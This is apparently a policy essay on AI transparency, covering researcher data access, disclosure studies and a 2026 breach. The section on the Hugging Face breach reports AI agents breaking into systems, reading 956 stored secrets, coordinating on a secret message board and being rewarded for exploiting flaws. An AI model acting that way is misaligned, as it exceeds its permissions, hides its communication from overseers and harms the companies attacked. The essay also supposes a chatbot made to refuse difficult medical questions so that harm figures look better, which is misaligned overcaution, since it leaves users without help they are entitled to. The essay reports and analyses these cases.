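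The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. For example, developers report cases of child sexual abuse material, but not how often people misuse their models in most other ways. They have warned about risks to entry-level workers, but have not published research on abuse of workers in their own supply chains. These gaps are consistent with the low marks Wan and colleagues gave companies for usage data. Companies seem more willing to publish evidence that people find their products useful than evidence of harm.

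The reviewers also warn that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern disclosure "behind closed doors". Under California's SB 53, for example, companies send their incident reports to a state office, and the public can't request them. Confidential reports may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to act, but they don't help a sociologist who wants to know whether teenagers are becoming dependent on chatbots. That sociologist may be the first to notice a problem that no law yet requires anyone to report.

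### "Independence by permission"

Social media companies faced the same demands earlier. In an ambitious response, Meta let outside academics, led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, study the political effects of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. The researchers could change what consenting users saw and compare them with users whose feeds stayed the same, which is impossible with logs alone.

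In one of the experiments, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced Facebook's algorithmically ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. After three months, people with the chronological feed had seen more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes had hardly changed. The first papers on the experiments came out in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023.

The project had serious safeguards. The academics registered their plans in advance, took no money from Meta, and had the final say over what the papers concluded. They also let Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, watch them work. He judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think future collaborations should copy it. Only Meta's staff could work with the raw data. The academics depended on them to explain what data existed, and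 wouldn't have thought to ask for anything they didn't know Meta recorded.

Wagner's worry proved to be practical. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had changed its ranking algorithm during the experiment. Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to reduce misinformation, and these affected the comparison group, whose feeds the algorithm still ranked.

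Suppose, for example, that unreliable news normally makes up 4% of both kinds of feed, and that the emergency measures cut it to 3% in the ranked feed. The experiment would then seem to show that ranking protects people from misinformation, when in ordinary times it makes no difference.

Meta replied that it had announced the emergency measures publicly at the time. Guess and colleagues had also cautioned in their paper that the results might have been different outside an election campaign. Both points are fair and answer the suspicion that somebody hid the changes, but the comparison is still flawed because a reader of the paper couldn't tell how the usual algorithm performs. This problem affects the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes, though a different algorithm might have affected attitudes differently too.

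#### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

The closest equivalent to Meta's project at an AI company is a pilot that Anthropic (2026) ran in spring 2026 with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the non-profit evaluator METR. Each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

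Under the terms in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic could review the researchers' work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and details that would help people misuse Claude, but the researchers were free to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories in each study, mainly those that described how users got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. Anthropic also published the same tables the researchers received.

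These are good terms, and publishing the tables protects against selective reporting by anyone who uses them. But Wagner's objection still applies. Anthropic picked groups it already knew and trusted, ran every query itself, and can end the programme at any time. The pilot also left out business customers, and many of the effects on jobs will presumably appear first among them.

Its privacy protection also makes it hard to notice when Claude has misunderstood a question, because nobody reads the conversations. If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "none", Claude will find a problem in every one. Anthropic had the groups test their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text, but people use WildChat more casually than they use Claude, and some questions that had worked there failed on the Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld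 all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories. The Stanford group's striking result similarly depends on what Claude classifies as consequential.

CDT (2024), an American digital rights campaign group, had gone further, proposing that companies publish statistics on use in sensitive areas such as health and education, and develop ways for researchers to study chat logs directly without exposing users. Researchers who could read even a few hundred conversations, under supervision and with the users' consent, would catch many of the errors that occurred in the pilot.

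### A legal right to data in Europe

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data that doesn't depend on an invitation, and offers two routes to it. The article applies to very large online platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has formally designated.

Researchers apply to the company for data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. They don't need to work at a university, so non-profit groups qualify if they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.

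Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for data that the public can't see. This is usually the regulator in the country where the company has its European base. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, disclose who funds them, explain why they need the data, and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, a broad term that includes harm to elections, children and mental health. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the company to provide the data. The company then has 15 days to ask for a change, but only if it doesn't have the data or if handing them over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative.

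This reverses the position Meta's academics were in, because a regulator decides who is qualified and what is reasonable. It doesn't solve the problem of researchers not knowing what data to ask for, although companies must now publish a catalogue of the data they hold. It also doesn't let them run experiments on a platform's users.

Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and took two years to fine it €120 million. It found that X's terms banned researchers from automatically collecting even public data, and that its application process for data access put needless obstacles in their way. The fine also covered misleading account badges and a poor archive of advertisements.

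Whether Article 40 covers an AI chatbot depends on the type of service. Grok's public posts on X are part of a designated platform, so researchers can request them. A stand-alone chatbot is harder to classify, because the Act defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public, and a private conversation with ChatGPT is not spread to the public.

ChatGPT's search function might count as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. OpenAI reported that the function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation, and the Commission said it was assessing the figures. But designation might give researchers data only on what people search for, and not on their personal conversations with ChatGPT, such as those about divorce. The Act gives researchers no right to data from chatbots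 that don't search the web or have too few users. Legislators who want research on AI's social effects would do better to create a similar right for chatbots than to wait for the Act's definitions to be interpreted more broadly.

### Research without the developers

Researchers can also survey people. Surveys can reach people who have never used AI or have stopped using it, who don't appear in any log, and can cover several companies' products at once. But people remember their own habits badly and may not admit to some of them. Chatterji and colleagues cite this bias as a reason to use logs.

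Studying AI use through what people write online is cheaper but usually gives worse evidence. Marc Zao-Sanders gathered posts and articles in which people described using AI, and ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use. The OpenAI researchers think this sample was unrepresentative. They are probably right, since someone whose chatbot helped her through a bereavement has more reason to write about it than someone who got an email corrected. But their own figure of 1.9% is also incomplete. The importance of emotional use probably lies between what the two sources suggest, with its share of messages closer to the OpenAI figure.

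Donated conversations combine some of the strengths of surveys and logs. Europeans have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. A researcher can ask volunteers to request their chat history, share it with her, and answer questions about their health or work at the same time. If they do this twice, a year apart, she can see how their use and their lives changed over the same period. No developer has to approve the study. The researcher can also read the conversations, so she can correct the kind of classification errors that Anthropic's partners couldn't see.

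Few people will agree to give researchers their chat histories, and those who do will differ from those who don't. Volunteers may delete their most private conversations before sharing the rest. Their chats may also contain details about friends and relatives who never consented. WildChat avoided the shortage of volunteers by offering free use of a chatbot in exchange for the conversations, but this probably attracted people who wanted to save money or play with the technology.

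Official statistics are the best evidence of what happens to people's jobs, because tax and payroll records cover nearly everyone. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers to official records of their pay and hours, and found that chatbots had no significant effect on either up to 2024. AI has improved so much since then that the result may no longer hold, but the method is good because it connects each person's use of AI with their own pay and hours.

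Most labour statistics contain no such connection. An economist might find that a country has a million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its pre-pandemic trend, and that companies have hired fewer people without laying off more. She could fairly name AI as a possible cause, but she could not establish from these figures alone that it was the actual cause.

The number of "missing" jobs depends on the assumed growth trend. If 60 million white-collar jobs grew at 1.5% a year, there would be about 65.6 million after six years. If the underlying growth rate was really 1.2%, there would be only about 64.5 million, and a shortfall of about a million jobs would disappear with no change in actual employment.

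The gap, if it is real, could have several causes. Companies may have stopped hiring because AI does the work of junior staff, or because they hired too many people in 2021 and then faced higher interest rates. If the gap opened before many employers used AI, something else must have caused it at first, though AI could still account for a growing part of it later.

Economists can try to separate these causes by comparing occupations whose tasks AI can do with similar ones whose tasks it can't. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a group outside the AI companies, has begun to track such economic effects regularly in its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). A sharper test would compare employers that adopted AI early with similar employers that adopted it late, to see whose hiring fell first. Statistical offices have the hiring records, but AI developers have the most detailed records of which employers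 use AI, how much and for which tasks. The figures OpenAI publishes on individual users don't cover those employers.

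## What people and companies do with disclosed information

Most disclosure about AI is too recent to show whether it changes how anyone behaves. Economists have studied disclosure about restaurants and hospitals for much longer, with mixed results, and the best-known success now looks weaker than it did.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are the usual example of disclosure that works. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared inspections, sales-tax records and hospital admissions before and after the county introduced the grades in January 1998. They estimated that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Revenue was unrelated to hygiene before the grades, but afterward restaurants with an A took in 5% more than those with a B, a difference of about $20,000 a year for the average restaurant, which had revenue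 of roughly $400,000. Jin and Leslie also reported that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

The finding that hygiene grades reduced hospital admissions has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California a few years before the grades began, so admissions were already falling. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

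In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen more in Los Angeles than in central and northern California, but accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested the benefits of grading might have spread beyond the county. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find it implausible that the benefits spread across ten counties. The outbreak seems to have come mainly from one large ranch, and they think the reform of egg production that followed it is a better explanation.

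This also weakens the finding about inspection scores. Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to argue that scores rose because kitchens were cleaner, not just because inspectors had become more generous. Without that evidence, the 5% rise could reflect either. *Fudging the Nudge*, Daniel Ho's 2012 study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, gives some reason to suspect the inspectors' scoring. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

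The evidence that customers respond is stronger. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2020) worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. According to an earlier summary of the paper, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants, and by a further 9% when Yelp added a prominent warning. Restaurants that got a warning were also less likely to get a second one, which suggests that owners responded too.

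### Surgeons' report cards

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. They adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can notice signs of illness that are missing from the data. She can therefore improve her published rate by turning away patients who are sicker than their records suggest.

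*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested for this by comparing elderly bypass patients with elderly heart attack patients, using records from 1987 to 1994. Surgeons choose whom to operate on, but hospitals have little say in which heart attack patients they get, because a heart attack is an emergency. Relative to other states, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4–5% less ill, judging by how much hospital care they had needed the year before, while heart attack patients did not.

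Bypass operations increased, but only among healthier patients, who benefited slightly. Sicker heart attack patients did worse. Their rate of readmission with heart failure, normally 9.4%, rose by about 2.3 percentage points. The report cards helped some very ill patients reach teaching hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

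Several earlier studies had found large improvements in New York, but they counted only patients who had surgery. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying and 20 with a 10% risk. Her average death rate will be 2.8%. If she turns away the 20 sicker patients, it falls to 1%. But if those patients have a 20% risk of dying without surgery, average deaths among all 100 people rise from 2.8 to 4.8.

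An AI developer that had to publish how often its chatbot gives harmful medical advice could reduce the figure by making the chatbot refuse difficult medical questions. The figure would not show what happened to the people whose questions the chatbot refused.

### When disclosure changes conduct

Restaurant grades had several advantages over most disclosures about AI. A county inspector did the measuring, and an unhappy customer could easily go to another restaurant. Cleaning the kitchen was also an obvious way to get a better grade, whereas a surgeon could lower her patients' death rate without operating any better.

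Disclosed information can be wrong when companies do their own measuring. Shen and colleagues cite a 1994 check by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that the labels on 48% of sampled food products misstated their vitamin A and C content. They also point out that customers need alternatives in order to act on what they learn. If every chatbot that writes good news articles was trained on copyrighted journalism, a user who objects has no comparable chatbot to switch to.

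A single grade is also less useful when customers want different things. Leslie himself warned that grades for health insurers might fail because some people want low prices and others want the best care, and because insurers might aim for the grade itself (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). What people want from chatbots varies at least as much as what they want from health insurers.

When companies can choose whether to disclose information, it is hard to know what to infer about those that don't. In Maricopa County, Arizona, restaurants could choose whether to have their inspection grades posted online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Some of the restaurants that didn't post were dirty, but among restaurants with an A, the best were less likely to post their grade than the weaker ones,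 perhaps because they felt no need to prove themselves.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think disclosure laws nearly always fail. Their paper *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) found several hundred statutes requiring disclosures in three American states. It also reviewed the research on whether such rules help people make decisions, which mostly showed that they don't. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

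Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure depends on too many people doing too many things right. Legislators must choose the right information, companies must present it fairly, and readers must notice, understand and use it. Most people don't want to make every decision carefully, and each new notice leaves them less attention for the others. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American who read the privacy policy of every website she visited would need about 200 hours a year. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure laws can crowd out better regulation.

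In *TMI?*, a review of their book, Bubb agrees that many disclosures fail, but he sees no reason to presume against all of them and would test which ones work. He adds that some disclosures try to influence people rather than teach them. A large warning on a restaurant's page can put customers off without improving their understanding of food hygiene.

Experts and journalists can also use information that ordinary readers ignore, as Bloch-Wehba argues about public records. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument largely doesn't apply to this use, because it concerns standard notices for people about to make an unfamiliar choice. Almost no ChatGPT user will compare OpenAI's safety framework with its system cards, but the Midas Project did, and its complaint made the missing risk tiers public.

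Competitors can check disclosures too, though they do it out of self-interest. The juice maker POM Wonderful won the right to sue Coca-Cola over a misleading label while regulators were pursuing POM over its own health claims. All of these readers choose what to investigate based on their interests and budgets, so a disclosure that matters only to a small or poor group may go unread.

### New York City's hiring law

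New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, relies on both experts and ordinary readers. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

The main measure is the impact ratio, the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If the model that ranks job applications selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B, group B's ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law doesn't stop an employer from using a tool with a low ratio, so its effect depends on how other people react to the published figure.

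For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city interprets this phrase narrowly. For example, a tool qualifies if its score carries more weight than any other factor. Each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, and if it decides the tool doesn't, it needn't report this to anyone. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that discloses nothing has no tool, has an exempt one, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

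Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. That could mean the tools are fair, but an employer with a bad result also has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. It had surveyed 32 companies and found one breach, while the comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters never reached the department.

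The city could fix part of this by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses such a tool and, if it claims an exemption, why. Some employers would lie, but the city could punish a false statement much more easily than silence.

### The layoff tick-box

Since March 2025, New York State has asked larger employers, on the form they file to announce mass layoffs, whether technological innovation or automation was a reason and whether the technology was AI. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that about 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box. They included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, although both had publicly linked AI to needing fewer staff.

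If AI had contributed to layoffs at one in 20 of these companies and all had answered honestly, the chance that none of the 160 would tick the box would be 0.95^160, or less than one in 3,000. So either AI rarely contributed to layoffs or companies didn't report it, and the form doesn't show which. Employers gain nothing by ticking the box, may attract bad publicity if they do, and can usually name another cause, such as a reorganisation. The form also doesn't count jobs that companies leave unfilled because AI can do the work.

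### After the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach is the clearest case so far of disclosure about AI followed by action. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that unknown AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the agents were its own. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) describes the pressure that followed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted "far more details", Schulman asked for a transcript, and Greenblatt published a list of 13 areas to investigate. On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report. Five days later it agreed to let Greenblatt and two others investigate.

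OpenAI's technical report, published in August, contained damaging admissions. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a security tool had alerted staff to suspicious activity on 27 June, but they decided the test didn't need to stop. A different team had seen an agent using the secret message board a month earlier. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws.

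OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed GPT-6 Astra. It paused work again in September, when another research model gained limited internet access, and then introduced stricter rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a model needs a review before staff can use it more widely. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, other states told OpenAI to preserve documents, and California later sued. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that more than 100 companies signed an open letter about AI-powered cyberattacks.

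Publicity doesn't explain all of this. OpenAI had strong reasons to act anyway, since the agents had broken into its own systems and another company knew it had been attacked. The warnings in May and June are a rough comparison, because they stayed inside OpenAI and the testing continued. But by late July the agents had done much more harm, which may explain the different response better than publicity does.

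Publicity probably had more influence on how much OpenAI disclosed and on its decision to invite outsiders. The official inquiries also depended on publicity, since California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the breach. The best evidence of publicity's effect is that OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find the break-ins it had missed.

### How disclosure can do harm

Monika Zalnieriute calls it "transparency-washing" when companies use openness to divert attention from harder questions, such as how much power they should have. The accusation is hard to prove because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. California's SB 53, for example, seems to have replaced something stronger with publication, because it dropped the yearly audits in SB 1047. But SB 1047 had been vetoed, so the alternative may have been no law at all.

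An experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) shows that disclosure can make conduct worse. People guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, their average advice rose from about $20 to about $24, and the people guessing didn't discount it enough. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning. A developer that has published 200 pages about a model's risks might likewise feel freer to release it, though nobody has tested this.

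The evidence that companies game their disclosures is stronger. Shen and colleagues describe how American food companies listed sesame as an ingredient more often after a labelling law took effect, because they were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting sesame than for under-reporting it. A developer can similarly protect itself by stating that its training data "may include" personal information and copyrighted work, which is probably true of every large model.

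Developers can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. A reader who saw only that score could not correct for this.

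Candid companies can also attract more blame than silent ones, as LAION did. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer that complies fully with AB 2013 may give copyright owners the evidence to sue it. California's unfair competition law sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, while Anthropic's settlement over pirated books came to about $3,000 per book. At those rates, a developer that had used 100,000 pirated books could risk $300 million by disclosing it, but perhaps only $2,500 by omitting it, if a court counted the omission as one violation. This difference gives developers a motive to conceal, but it isn't evidence of how often they act on it.

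OpenAI's troubles after the breach are weaker evidence for this objection, because California is suing it over its conduct and not for being candid. Silence would also have been risky, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

Requiring a company to report what it knows can give it a reason not to find out. Under a 1992 American law, people selling older homes must disclose any lead paint they know about but don't have to test for it, so testing may only create a problem for the seller. An AI developer that must report incidents has a similar reason to keep poor logs. There is little direct evidence that AI companies do this, and Anthropic found the break-ins it had missed by looking for them when no law required it to.

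Legislators can reduce this incentive by requiring companies to look for problems as well as report them. They can also make reporting safer. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for unintentionally breaking a rule if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. A similar rule for AI would need to exclude serious harm, or companies could use it to escape responsibility for events like the Hugging Face breach.

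### Transparency and trust

Even accurate disclosure may not make people trust a company more. The philosopher Onora O'Neill observed in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that public institutions had become more open while people said they trusted them less. She argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that transparency does little to prevent deception. People who know their words will be public may write more evasively, and large amounts of unsorted information can make false statements harder to spot. O'Neill thinks people need information they can check, so they can judge who deserves their trust.

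One reply to O'Neill is that disclosure makes some deception riskier, because outsiders can compare a company's promises with its conduct, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI. O'Neill could accept this, since these outsiders are checking what the company said. But it means her objection applies mainly to disclosures that nobody can check, not to transparency in general.

A loss of trust can also be a good result of disclosure. People had good reason to trust OpenAI less once they learned from its technical report that staff had let a test continue after an alarm.

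The kind of information matters as well as the amount. René Kizilcec (2016) ran an experiment with 103 students whose online course adjusted the marks they gave one another. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system more if they received an explanation of the adjustment. Also showing them the original marks they had received and the full calculation removed this gain in trust. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a developer can't win trust just by publishing more.

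Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that there was little trust in the leading AI companies in September, weeks after OpenAI's disclosures. When four of them endorsed a possible pause in development, critics suspected they wanted to preserve their lead over competitors. Anthropic was warning about the dangers of AI while preparing to raise a reported $100 billion. More information about the models would not remove these suspicions, because they concern the companies' motives. A pause might be more convincing if outsiders could verify it and the companies calling for it had the most to lose.
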